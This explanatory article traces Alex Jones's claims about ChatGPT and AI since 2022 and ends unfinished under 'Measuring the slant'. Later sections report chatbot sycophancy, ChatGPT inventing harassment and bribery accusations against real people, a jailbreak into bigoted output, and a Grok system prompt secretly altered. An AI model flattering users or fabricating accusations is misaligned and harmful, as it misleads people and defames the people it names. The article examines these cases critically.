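# Alex Jones on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2022

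## Jones, Infowars and his view of AI before ChatGPT

Alex Jones is an American broadcaster and conspiracy theorist who works from Austin, Texas. He founded Infowars, a website and talk-show operation, in the late 1990s and ran it until April 2026. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Jones had already spent years on air telling versions of a story about machines, a secret elite and the devil.

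Jones began in local radio. After an Austin station fired him in the mid-1990s, he started broadcasting from home through the Infowars website, whose domain name cost him $9, according to ABC News' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026). Accounts of the founding year differ. A caption in The Daily Beast's *Alex Jones Signs Off From Infowars With Unhinged Tirade* gives 1997, while Weber's *Alex Jones' Infowars site has finally shut down* (2026) gives 1999. Jones had two employees and a tiny office in 2004, more than 60 employees by 2010, and four studios and a warehouse by 2024.

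Jones's audience grew along with his claims. He told listeners that the US government had carried out or failed to stop the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nover (2026) reports in *Inside the Onion's quest to turn Infowars into a comedic revenge story* that Jones also claimed that chemicals in the water turn frogs gay, that the government uses "weather weapons" on its own citizens, and that the yogurt maker Chobani imports "migrant rapists." Chobani sued over the last claim, and Jones apologized when he settled.

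### How Infowars made its money

The operation centered on *The Alex Jones Show*, which aired daily on radio and online. Other hosts filled some of the hours, and staff wrote articles for the sites. In a garbled voice memo from August 2019, Jones complained to his longtime collaborator Paul Joseph Watson that publishing 15 articles a day did less for him than Watson's own promotion would. An Infowars article is therefore not necessarily a statement by Jones, and it matters who wrote or spoke a given line.

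The income came largely from selling dietary supplements, stored food, toothpaste and clothing. The best evidence about this trade is a cache of messages from Jones's phone, which became public during the Sandy Hook lawsuits and which the Southern Poverty Law Center's *'Absolutely Bonkers'* (2023) examines. The business manager, Tim Fruge, sent Jones the store's daily sales totals at least 270 times. According to one message, a beet extract called VasoBeet cost $4 and sold for $39.95, a markup of about 900%, or for $19.95 on sale, a markup of about 400%.

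Jones mixed sales pitches into his news segments. On January 28, 2020, as the first reports of COVID-19 spread, he warned his audience that storable food was selling out everywhere and that his own supplier could still deliver. Fruge reported $245,000 in food sales for that day, out of a total of about $405,000. He had reported $110,000 the evening before the broadcast. The sales show that Jones had a financial stake in the fear he was describing, though the increase doesn't measure the effect of his warning, since news of the virus would have sold some food without it.

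Infowars sold 3,458 branded face masks in two weeks that spring, but in June Jones led an anti-mask rally at the Texas Capitol. None of this shows whether he believes what he says about any particular subject, including AI. Two former associates told the Southern Poverty Law Center that contempt for customers was common inside the company, and one recalled Jones boasting that his fans would "buy anything." Both had left Jones's circle by then, and he did not respond to the group's requests for comment.

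### The Sandy Hook judgments

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 first graders and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Jones told his audience that the massacre was a hoax, staged by "crisis actors" to win support for gun control. Relatives of the dead later testified that his followers had threatened them with death and rape, harassed them in person and abused them online. Several families, along with an FBI agent who had responded to the shooting, took Jones to court in Texas and Connecticut. They accused him and his company, Free Speech Systems, of defaming them and causing them emotional distress.

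Judges in both states ruled against Jones by default because he and his lawyers had improperly withheld records from the families, as Fortune (2022) reported. The trials that followed set only the damages, so no jury decided whether he was liable. Jones has called those proceedings show trials, though he was allowed to testify and conceded under oath that the shooting was "100% real."

In the summer of 2022 a Texas jury awarded about $49 million to Neil Heslin and Scarlett Lewis, the parents of a six-year-old boy killed at the school. In October a Connecticut jury awarded $965 million, which brought the total to more than $1 billion (Michigan Public, 2022). The Connecticut judge then raised that award above $1.4 billion. Appeals have since reduced it to $1.25 billion, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's challenge.

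A state appeals court reduced the Texas award much further on August 21, 2026, to about $6 million (Vertuno, 2026, *Court slashes $50M judgment against Alex Jones*). The court kept $4.1 million in compensation and applied the state's cap on punitive damages, $750,000 for each of the two parents. It did not change the finding of defamation. Jones called the ruling "a gigantic victory for the First Amendment." As of that day, he had not paid the families anything.

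### When "Infowars" stops meaning Jones

Jones filed for bankruptcy in late 2022, and the fight over who gets Infowars has continued since. The satirical outlet The Onion won an auction for the company's assets in November 2024, but the bankruptcy judge threw out the result, citing problems with the process and The Onion's bid. In August 2025 a Texas state judge, Maya Guerra Gamble, appointed a receiver (a manager who answers to the court) to take over and sell the assets, according to Fortune (2025).

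The Onion submitted its proposed Infowars deal on April 20, 2026, and it needed Guerra Gamble's approval. Collins (2026) reports the terms in the Associated Press article *This is not an Onion headline*. The Onion would get an exclusive license to the Infowars name, website and social media accounts for six months, with an option for six more, and would pay $81,000 a month to cover rent, utilities and other costs. On April 29 a Texas appeals court gave Jones a reprieve, and the next day the families appealed to the state's supreme court.

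Jones lost the studio anyway. He said the receiver had stopped paying for rent, internet and satellite. Michigan Public's *The Onion's bid to take over Infowars* (2026) quotes him calling the April 30 broadcast "the last official Infowars show." The Star-Telegram's *Infowars shuts down website ahead of pending hearing on Onion takeover* reports that on May 1 Infowars displayed an "Off Air" message while Jones streamed from a new site, AlexJonesLive.com. He had told listeners that the new stream would be "the exact same show" under the name *Alex Jones Show*.

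On July 2, 2026, The Onion announced "the new InfoWars" in a social media post that forum user lamplighter (2026) shared in *The Onion Debuts Infowars Parody*. The comedian Tim Heidecker plays the host, a ranting parody of Jones, and declared in character, "We have officially taken over Infowars now." Some coverage treated the takeover as complete, including St. Clair (2026), who wrote of an "acquisition" in *InfoWars is finally back, but not quite as you remember it*. But Vertuno reported for the Associated Press in August that the license was still on hold and that The Onion was running its page without authority to use Infowars' intellectual property. Ownership of the brand depends on the liquidation, which Jones's appeals have stalled.

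Infowars material published up to April 30, 2026 comes from Jones or his staff. A video released under that name in July 2026 or later is very likely parody. *The Onion's New InfoWars Is a Hotbed of Edgy Comedy* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the parody had 140,000 YouTube subscribers and 218,000 Instagram followers by mid-August. Since May, Jones has broadcast on his new sites, his personal X account and radio stations. Viewers can't tell the two apart by the set either. *ALEX JONES RETURNS TO FORMER INFOWARS STUDIO* (Alex Jones Live, 2026), a press release from Jones's new outfit dated September 24, announced that he was going back to the Austin studio that had housed Infowars for more than 15 years.

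### The globalists and the "alien force"

"Globalists" is Jones's name for a small elite that he says secretly plans to rule and shrink humanity. The Week's *Alex Jones shares some interesting thoughts on Donald Trump, aliens, and Satan* quotes at length one of his fuller accounts of them, from a 2016 broadcast. He put their number at "a few thousand people" and described them as "an elite playing God" who are building a world where "normal human life is over." He said they manipulate Americans through an "algorithm of tyranny" so sophisticated that it "can even predict the future." His theory therefore included something like a computer six years before ChatGPT, though he may have used the word "algorithm" loosely.

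Jones claimed that a nonhuman force was behind the elite. "It's the devil, okay?" he said, then described it as "an alien force, not of this world, attacking humanity." He said the Bible and other ancient texts describe this force. The Week's writer summed up his claim as a warning about alien overlords, which suggests extraterrestrials, but Jones's own wording is closer to scripture. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what the force was or what it was doing, but insisted that "this is not human intelligence."

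It is hard to say what evidence could count against a story like this. Jones said the globalists had described their plan "in their own words," but he cited no document in the passage. He supported Donald Trump but allowed that Trump might be a psychological operation by the other side. Even then, he said, Trump would be "a revelation of the awakening," so Trump fit his story either way. New enemies can also be added easily. In his last Infowars broadcast, ten years later, Jones called The Onion's chief executive a "confessed satanist" and said the CIA had scripted his court hearings.

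Jones objects to who controls technology and what they intend to do with it, not to technology itself. In the same 2016 remarks he demanded "the advanced life extension" for himself, along with space travel and "inter-dimensional travel," which he said God had promised and Satan was trying to steal. This puts him close to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend their lives and abilities beyond current human limits.

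The following year, he described how the plot would work. In remarks that The Advocate quoted in August 2017, he claimed that public acceptance of transgender people was a step meant to soften everyone up, so that "you'll accept the brain chips and everything else." The aim, he said, was "to end your humanity." In the quoted passage, his only support for this claim about hidden intent was that "they're now admitting" it, and he did not say who "they" were.

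### The broadcast of September 6, 2017

A few weeks later, a segment of Jones's show presented robots as a danger in themselves. His partner on the show that day was Mike Cernovich, a lawyer and internet personality who had begun hosting one hour a week of the program in May, according to CNN (2017). The surviving account of the exchange is Salon's *Alex Jones, Mike Cernovich warn of dangers of brain-eating robots*, a mocking article about the segment, which the monitoring site Right Wing Watch had picked out first. Salon's headline attributes the warning to both men, but the quotations make it fairly clear who said what.

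Jones said that AI was already at work. "The computer is already warring humans against each other," he told listeners, using "the race narrative" and "the culture narrative," and then bringing in "foreign stimuli like the Islamicists" to "supercharge" the conflict. Cernovich agreed and said the "next evolution" would be "little quantum A.I. bots" that someone could send into a part of the brain without the person knowing, with effects like those of *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that infects humans and animals. Jones interrupted to say that soldiers had been living with this for about 20 years, because the military gives them an "anti-stress vaccine" that is "really a nanotech virus" and eats parts of the brain.

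Neither man, as quoted, offered any evidence. Jones named no program, laboratory or company, and did not make clear what he meant by "the computer." A weaker claim would have been worth arguing about in 2017, that the software social networks use to rank posts promotes content that makes people angry at each other. But such software has no intentions, and Jones described something that "wants to take us over." His grammar leaves it unclear whether "it" is the computer, the Islamists or a power behind both.

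He also left open whether the globalists control this computer or have lost control of it. Salon called it a "rogue" program, but that word doesn't appear in the lines quoted from Jones. "The computer" in his 2017 account plays much the same role as the nonhuman intelligence that he said in 2016 was attacking humanity from outside.

### What ChatGPT changed

The AI that most people encountered after 2022 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure scores the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the true next token. The error is small when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce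 the error. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can write by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the text. It also learns many facts during training, but nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so the model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

A model at that stage continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. To make a chatbot, developers train it further on sample conversations written by people, then have people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second program learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the model toward answers that score well. Refusals come largely from the same process, because the people comparing answers follow company guidelines on which requests the model should decline. A chatbot's politeness, caution and whatever political slant it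 has therefore depend partly on its makers' choices and partly on the original text. The same training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's views or framing, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had sold developers access to language models since 2020, but on November 30, 2022, it put ChatGPT on a free public web page, and more than a million people tried it within days. Until then, Jones's listeners had nothing to compare with his claims about "the computer." Now they could question a chatbot themselves, and in 2024 Jones interviewed ChatGPT on his show.

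## AI as part of a globalist and satanic plan

Less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Jones had worked AI into his story about the globalists. On May 16, 2023, he appeared on *War Room*, the show of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. Bannon said that new facts emerged every day to support Jones's "theory of the case" and asked what he made of it. Jones replied with a short speech about AI and immortality. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, published the transcript as *Alex Jones says Elon Musk "more and more is joining our team"* (2023).

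Jones named three men. Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who predicts a singularity, the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes very fast. Klaus Schwab founded the World Economic Forum, which hosts a yearly gathering of politicians and executives in Davos. Jones said that "all these people" hold "closed life extension meetings in big cities around the world," and that celebrities such as William Shatner and Joe Rogan also attend.

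### The argument from immortality

Jones's speech comes down to four claims:

1. Rich and famous people meet behind closed doors a couple of times a year to discuss extending their lives.
2. Most of them go because they want to live forever.
3. They promote AI and the singularity as part of that project.
4. They will let an AI arms race run and "not worry about it," because the wealthy "will basically live forever."

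Jones did not mention the devil that day, and he said most of the people who attend are "not bad people." He argued that a few selfish people expect to gain enormously from AI and don't care what it does to everyone else.

Kurzweil does want to live forever and does promote the singularity, which he predicted for 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He also co-wrote a 2004 book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. But he published these ideas in books anyone could buy, so they are poor evidence of a secret. Jones gave no name, date or city for any of the closed meetings.

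The weakest step in the argument is from wanting immortality to being indifferent to the risks of AI. Someone who expects to live for centuries has more to lose from an AI disaster than someone who expects to live for thirty years, so people who want to live forever have a reason to worry about an arms race. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil devotes a chapter to the dangers of the technologies he celebrates.

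Jones accepts much of Kurzweil's forecast and objects mainly to who will benefit. Joe Allen, a conservative critic of transhumanism, thinks Jones accepts too much. In Salon's *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025), Allen placed Jones on the fringe of the right, among people who take the singularity "entirely too seriously." That objection is weak by itself, since many people who build AI also expect it to surpass human intelligence. The problem with Jones's argument is the motives he assigns.

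### What Harari and Schwab said

Only weeks before the *War Room* broadcast, Harari (2023) told a conference audience in *AI And The Future Of Humanity* that AI was gaining mastery of language, which people use to make laws, money and religions. He said AI with that skill could form intimate relationships with people and change their political views without having any feelings of its own. He asked governments to ban the public release of powerful new AI tools until they were safe, but would let research continue. The first regulation he proposed would require an AI to disclose that it is an AI.

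He also used the phrase "arms race," and he wanted to slow the race down. He rejected the objection that democracies would then fall behind dictatorships. He argued that uncontrolled AI would instead favor dictatorships, because it would spread chaos, which they handle better than open societies do. This contradicts Jones's portrayal of him as indifferent.

Some of Harari's lines could sound like threats out of context. He said that AI might bring "the end of human history," then immediately explained that he meant the end of the part that humans dominate. He called AI an "alien intelligence," meaning software that people had built on Earth, while Jones had used "alien" in 2016 to describe the force behind the globalists. Harari also addressed a theory that Jones had promoted in 2017, telling the audience that nobody needs to put chips in people's brains to control them, because stories have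 always been enough.

Harari also said that the programs that choose which posts people see on social networks have increased polarization by favoring whatever holds attention. Jones had skipped this weaker claim in 2017.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. Two people Jones casts as conspirators, Harari and Kurzweil, disagreed about the proposal. Harari signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, whom Jones presented on *War Room* as an opponent of the globalists. Kurzweil did not sign, and objected that the proposal was too vague and that those who paused might fall behind those who didn't.

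Schwab's writing is closer to advocacy. In his book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), he welcomed the merging of digital, physical and biological technology, though he also warned that it could worsen inequality. In 2020 he began promoting a "Great Reset," a loose program for rebuilding economies after the pandemic. People can reasonably object to an unelected forum of executives and heads of government setting out such programs. Jones went much further in 2025, when he told Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, that the Great Reset meant the "purposeful planned depopulation of the earth," and that the United Nations had made Schwab's forum "co-equal" to its own governing body. The two organizations signed a cooperation agreement in 2019, but it gave the forum no such rank.

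Jones often turns public statements into proof of a plot by speaking in his opponents' voices. On *War Room* he presented the plan as if he were quoting it: "We're going to push the super technology." He didn't say who had spoken or written those words. With Carlson he told viewers to read the globalists' own writings, then gave the contents himself, without citing a title or page: "The future isn't human. People are bad. Families are bad." Anyone who later finds Harari discussing the end of human dominance may take it as confirmation, even though Harari was arguing for ways to prevent it.

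### Demons, drugs and the Antichrist

Jones most clearly calls the AI project demonic in *Alex Jones Warns of the Globalist Death Cult*, an interview with Carlson from about mid-October 2025. It runs for more than two hours, and much of it concerns Ukraine, a supposed Democratic plan for civil war, and Jones's court cases. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the context makes clear who made the main remarks about AI.

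About 24 minutes in, Jones said that the globalists want "these AI gods that take over," and called this "real super demon stuff." He may have been speaking figuratively, since he had just compared the plan to the work of a comic-book villain. An hour later he made a literal claim about DMT, a powerful hallucinogen that he said he had never taken. He said that almost everyone who takes it meets creatures that tell them to wipe out the human population and become gods. When people in the technology industry go deeper into these drugs, he said, the creatures explain "the system they're going to build, the AI, the takeover." Soon after, he spoke of people who "dial into demons and fallen angels."

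Jones claimed that demons give the plan for AI to the people who build it. He did not say that chatbots are demons or that demons speak through them.

He offered only hearsay as evidence, saying that he knew people who had received the message and that studies had recorded groups of people hallucinating it together. He named no study and no AI developer. Research on such visions doesn't match his description. Alan Davis, Roland Griffiths and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 people in 2020 about beings they had met on DMT, and most described the beings as benevolent. Love, kindness and joy were the most common emotions. Even a developer who got an idea from a hallucination would have to turn it into code and mathematics, which other engineers could examine. Companies keep many details of their models secret, but the basic method of training a language model is public, and university groups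 have used it to build their own.

Other conservatives had made milder versions of the claim years earlier. In *Anti-trans crusader Michael Knowles thinks literal demons live inside artificial intelligence* (2023), the blog We Hunted the Mammoth quotes remarks that Knowles, a conservative commentator, made that March. The headline overstates his position. Knowles said he was not calling AI the devil, only that "evil spirits can use these things." A believer could say the same of other technologies, such as the telephone, and no observation of how AI behaves could disprove the claim.

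Jones also raised the Antichrist with Carlson when he asked about Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance technology company Palantir. Thiel had recently given four sold-out talks on the Antichrist in San Francisco, according to The Irish Times (2025). Jones said he had tried to get a ticket. He defended Thiel against people who found it sinister that Thiel would discuss the subject, and argued that everyone, including Trump, should be discussing the Book of Revelation. Jones didn't say in this exchange that AI was the Antichrist or his tool, although the video's title includes the phrase "Rise of the Antichrist." Carlson, not Jones, said that "the internet's demonic."

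Jones also uses the word "demonic" freely for opponents. On April 9, 2026, after Trump attacked him online, he told his audience that the president "by the day becomes more demonic" (Media Matters, *Alex Jones responds to Trump's attack on him*, 2026). The word alone therefore doesn't show that he is making a claim about spirits, but the passage about DMT does, because there he described beings that speak, give orders and have a plan.

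### Musk as an ally who builds AI

On *War Room* Jones said that Musk was increasingly "joining our team" because he saw how "dystopian" the globalists' future would be. As proof, he quoted Musk as saying, "Beware of those that worship AI Gods." This may be a loose paraphrase of Musk, who, according to The Irish Times, likened the unchecked acceleration of AI to the creation of a "digital God."

But Musk was an odd choice of ally against an AI arms race. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and a month before Jones spoke he had told Carlson that he would build a rival to ChatGPT, which he considered too politically correct. His company xAI released its chatbot, Grok, that November. Musk still worried about AI while competing to build it. When xAI unveiled Grok 4 in July 2025, he called the development "terrifying," according to The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins*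 (2025).

Musk restored Jones's account on X in December 2023 after polling users, according to Fortune's *Alex Jones*, a page that collects the magazine's coverage. Gratitude may have affected Jones's judgment, though he had already praised Musk seven months earlier.

By October 2025 Jones had a way to reconcile the two. He told Carlson that the globalists want "one AI," while Musk wants many AIs that nobody controls centrally. He did not mention Grok in that passage. The distinction matters because a single dominant system would give its owner enormous power, which competition might limit. But the arms race that Jones had blamed on the globalists in 2023 could also be described as many companies building rival systems. Competition gives each company a reason to skip safety work that would slow it down, so using it to limit concentrated power can make accidents more likely.

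Jones seemed to notice the difficulty. He said that he did not favor AI but that it was "not going away," and asked Carlson whether even Musk's version "just turns bad." Carlson replied that he had no idea, and Jones moved on to Trump's presidency.

### Trump and the data centers

Trump supported the AI industry from the first days of his second term. In January 2025 he announced Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure, though Fox News reported that Musk doubted its backers had the money. Nine months later, in the Carlson interview, Jones criticized Trump for taking a COVID-19 booster and for considering long-range missiles for Ukraine. He gave Trump "an A plus" on the economy and cited $10 trillion in promised investment. He didn't object to the AI projects Trump was promoting.

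Jones broke with Trump in April 2026 over the war with Iran. TheWrap quotes him calling the president "a rotting husk of the old Trump." His harshest documented remarks about AI came in the following weeks, and Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* (2026) collects several. On May 13 he said AI was "being deployed to make us obsolete" and that there was "not enough hype of how dangerous this is." Four days later he called data centers "the new system to rape us." On June 1 he said "the globalists are deploying it to replace us."

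The break may have freed Jones to attack a policy that Trump favored, but the timing doesn't prove it. Opposition to data centers was growing among Democrats and Republicans across the country that spring, and Candace Owens, Carlson and Mike Cernovich were also criticizing the centers. In the quoted remarks, Jones blames the globalists and "we" without naming Trump.

Some of what Jones said on June 1 was ordinary political complaint about data centers' noise and water use, and about the country letting companies deploy AI without "any controls" or "any studies." He exaggerated when he said data centers take "almost all the water," although a large one can strain a local supply. He also claimed that "numbers" already showed AI harming young people's intelligence and relationships, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that nobody would study it. The next day Trump signed an order asking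 companies to let the government test new models for cybersecurity risks before release. Compliance was voluntary, so Jones could still argue that controls were weak, but not that there were none.

Jones had come close to Harari's position by demanding controls, though Harari had asked for much stricter ones three years earlier. Bannon had moved in the same direction, and that spring he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter urging the government to test and approve AI models. Trump continued to defend the industry, and in August he told an interviewer that data centers were building their own power plants, according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026).

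### The open dispute over control

Jones is right that control of advanced AI is an urgent question. A few companies build the strongest systems, and the people who run them publicly say the results could be catastrophic. Musk told a court in 2026 that AI "could kill us all," as Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate* reports. He was suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom he accuses of turning a charity into a profit machine. But the economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon that talk of superintelligence helps AI companies raise money, which is a reason to be careful with Jones's call for more hype about the danger.

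Much of the argument over who should control these systems is public. On May 16, 2023, the same day that Jones appeared on *War Room*, Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. He warned them that if AI goes wrong, "it could go quite wrong," according to the Miami Herald. By the spring of 2026, the Trump administration was divided over regulation. David Sacks, its former AI czar, reportedly opposed it, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted greater barriers to models like Mythos, which was made by the AI company Anthropic and can exploit software flaws, according to Media Matters. On June 12, the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, after its officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to agree on how to address the White House's concerns.

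The powerful people fighting over who controls AI are not carrying out one plan, though a listener who heard only about the fight might think Jones had been right. Musk and Altman run competing companies and have opposed each other in court, and officials disagree about how far to restrain developers. Jones could answer that the quarrel is staged, but he would need a document, a recording or a witness to show that the rivals had secretly agreed, and in his remarks on AI he has offered none. The danger does not depend on such an agreement either. If each company believes its rivals will release a powerful system first, each has a reason to hurry, and together they can bring about an outcome none of them wanted.

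## The 2024 interview with ChatGPT and the charge of political bias

In early 2023 American conservatives complained that OpenAI had given ChatGPT a left-wing slant, a narrower charge than Jones's and much easier to check. The phrase "woke AI" had been circulating on right-wing social media since December 2022, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Flux's *Right wing figures are reusing their bogus complaints about the media* (2023), which mocks the campaign. In February Christopher Rufo, an activist who had fought critical race theory in schools, used the phrase on Twitter, where he had half a million followers, to object to President Joe Biden's order calling for AI that "advances equity."

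The best-known example was ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem admiring Trump. On January 31, 2023, the managing editor of AllSides, a site that rates media bias, opened a new account and asked for poems admiring Biden and Trump. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports that ChatGPT wrote the first and declined to write the second. Fox reporters got the same refusal, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, and Musk called the bias "extremely concerning." Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that ChatGPT refused again in mid-April but agreed to write about Trump in early May. One refusal proves little, because a chatbot picks its words partly by chance, but several people had seen this one over about ten weeks, so the complaint was accurate when conservatives made it.

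ChatGPT gave these testers different and unreliable reasons for refusing. In the case that *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) describes, ChatGPT answered that it was not programmed to produce anything "partisan, biased or political in nature." That can't have been the rule, since it had just called Biden "a leader with a heart so true." It told AllSides that it tried to stay neutral and that admiring certain people was inappropriate, and it told Fox that it had no personal opinions.

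Musk repeated the charge in an interview with Carlson that Fox News aired on April 17, 2023. He said ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" and described his planned rival, TruthGPT, as a "maximum truth-seeking AI." Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reports that Musk had formed a company, X.AI Corp, in Nevada on March 9, so he was criticizing a future competitor. It also reports that days after ChatGPT's release he had called it "scary good" and complained that the news media were ignoring it because "ChatGPT is not a far left cause."

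News reports on the campaign feature Rufo and Musk, not Jones, and what Infowars published about chatbot bias in those months is poorly documented. In January 2023, the same month that ChatGPT would not write praise of Trump, it wrote about the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, from Jones's point of view at the request of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The text, which opens NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023), accused the media and the government of using "crisis actors," as Jones had said of Sandy Hook. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT with 100 false stories and got false text for 80 of them.

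### The special report of August 31

Jones questioned ChatGPT in a special report in the summer of 2024. The evidence comes from Knowledge Fight, a podcast in which Dan Friesen and Jordan Holmes critique Jones's broadcasts. In the one-sentence description of episode *#960* (2024), titled "August 31, 2024" and released on September 2, they wrote that Jones "had the best idea of his recent career," which was to do a confrontational interview with ChatGPT.

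That sentence is nearly the whole written record. It establishes that the interview happened, roughly when, and that the hosts found it confrontational, but it doesn't include Jones's questions, ChatGPT's answers or what Jones thought they proved. The hosts' criticism is only in the audio, which is listed at 85 minutes in Knowledge Fight's episode list. "Best idea" could be sarcasm or real delight. Anyone who claims that ChatGPT confessed something to Jones that day would need to produce the recording as evidence.

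Another host, Clark, had recently tried the same method and published the transcript, which makes the method easier to examine than the broadcast. In *I asked ChatGPT when was Trump shot*, he questioned the voice version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania on July 13, 2024. ChatGPT answered that Trump had not been shot and that Clark might have seen misinformation. Clark replied, "I think you're overtly lying, or whoever programmed you is." The chatbot repeated its mistake, then made concessions as he pressed it with leading questions.

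Clark's suspicion was reasonable on its face, because ChatGPT had denied a widely known fact and told him to check his sources. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on text that ended in 2023, so the program had no information about the shooting unless it searched the web. A lie and missing information would produce the same denial. Clark could have told them apart by asking who won the final of the European soccer championship, which Spain won the day after the shooting. Nobody had a reason to hide that result, but a model with old information would have failed to give it too.

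### One question, asked two ways

Suppose an interviewer asks a chatbot, "Did the World Economic Forum help write your rules?" A likely answer is that OpenAI writes them, that it consults outside experts, and that no public evidence shows the forum took part. Then suppose he asks, "At which meeting did the World Economic Forum give OpenAI its list of banned topics, and why are you covering for them?" The subject hasn't changed, but the second question assumes that the list exists, that there was a meeting, and that the chatbot knows about both. (The example is invented, and real replies vary.)

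Chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with the user, including an interviewer whose questions assume a premise. Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by asking five chatbots factual questions, then challenging the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of the five, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of the questions. The challenge contained no new information, so the program was responding only to disapproval. An interviewer who sounds angry and certain applies the same pressure, whether he means to or not. Developers have worked on the problem since, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas.

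The second question might also trigger a refusal, since it accuses real organizations of misconduct and companies train chatbots to be careful with such accusations. To an audience, "I can't help with that" sounds like an attempt to protect someone. Jones encountered a similar refusal in 2026, when an AI avatar would not discuss the Barbary slave trade. A refusal can indicate which requests the developers wanted the program to decline, or that a filter is too broad, but not whether the accusation is true. The interviewer could check by making the same accusation against an organization that nobody suspects, such as a stamp-collecting society. If the chatbot refuses that too, its refusal to discuss the forum is not a sign that the forum is hiding something.

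A detailed answer is the worst result, because a language model produces likely text, and the most likely text after "at which meeting" is the name of a meeting. Such text can be convincing even when it is false. In 2023, Jonathan Turley, a conservative law professor, learned that ChatGPT had said a student accused him of sexual harassment on a class trip to Alaska, and had cited a Washington Post article. Turley (2023) explains in *Defamed by ChatGPT* that there was no trip, accusation or article. ChatGPT produced the false report when Eugene Volokh, another law professor, asked for at least five examples of harassment by law professors, with quotations from newspapers. It gave five examples to meet the request, and several were false.

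Turley offered his case as a sign that political bias in AI could extend to false accusations. That's possible, but bias isn't needed to explain the error, since ChatGPT made a similar one about a whistleblower in rural Australia. Brian Hood, a mayor there, threatened to sue the same month because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery that he had in fact reported.

Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, gave ChatGPT 40 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. ChatGPT matched the site's rating half the time and struggled to give consistent answers. An interviewer who asks a question once, on air, can't tell whether ChatGPT would usually give the same answer. He would need to repeat the question several times in new conversations, with the premise removed and then with the opposite premise, and broadcast all the results.

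### Why a chatbot's admission isn't testimony

ChatGPT's statements about OpenAI come from text written by other people, from its later training, and from any instructions the developers put before the conversation. They lack the value of a witness's account because ChatGPT has no firsthand knowledge of what happened at the company. When it writes "I was programmed to hide that," the sentence may come only from the many stories in which a machine makes such a confession.

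In *It Was Smart for an AI*, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) tested ChatGPT's claim that it would not write offensive content, and got it to write bigoted content. According to Lawfare, ChatGPT then promised in a podcast interview with Wittes to stop producing racist and misogynistic material. The promise was empty because a conversation with one user doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so the next user would have used the same program. If a chatbot's promises about its future behavior are worthless, its confessions about its past behavior also deserve little trust.

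The weight of an admission depends on how much likelier it is when the accusation is true than when it is false. If a chatbot under pressure agrees 90% of the time when its makers are hiding something and 85% of the time when they aren't, its admission should raise the odds that the accusation is true by a factor of about 1.06 (0.90 divided by 0.85). A listener who was 10% sure of the accusation should then be about 10.5% sure. These numbers are illustrative, but the Claude 1.3 result shows how high the rate of false admissions can be.

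There are exceptions. Developers usually give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and users can sometimes get it to repeat them. In February 2025, users of Musk's chatbot, Grok, found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive confirmed it and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and it told some users that its creators had instructed it to. This was roughly correct, as xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorization to make Grok respond in a particular way on a political topic.

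The admission alone would have been weak evidence even then. The case was strong because many people saw the same odd behavior without asking for it and the company confirmed the cause. Betley and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Tell me about yourself*, that models can have some accurate information about their own training. They trained models to make risky choices without describing the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. But the researchers asked plain questions and already knew the right answer, while an interviewer who supplies the answer in his question is leading the model and has no known answer to check its reply against.

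Both Grok episodes support Jones's general suspicion better than anything a chatbot is known to have told him, because they show that someone inside an AI company can secretly steer a chatbot's political answers. Both also happened at the company of Elon Musk, whom Jones had presented as the alternative to the globalists.

### Measuring the slant

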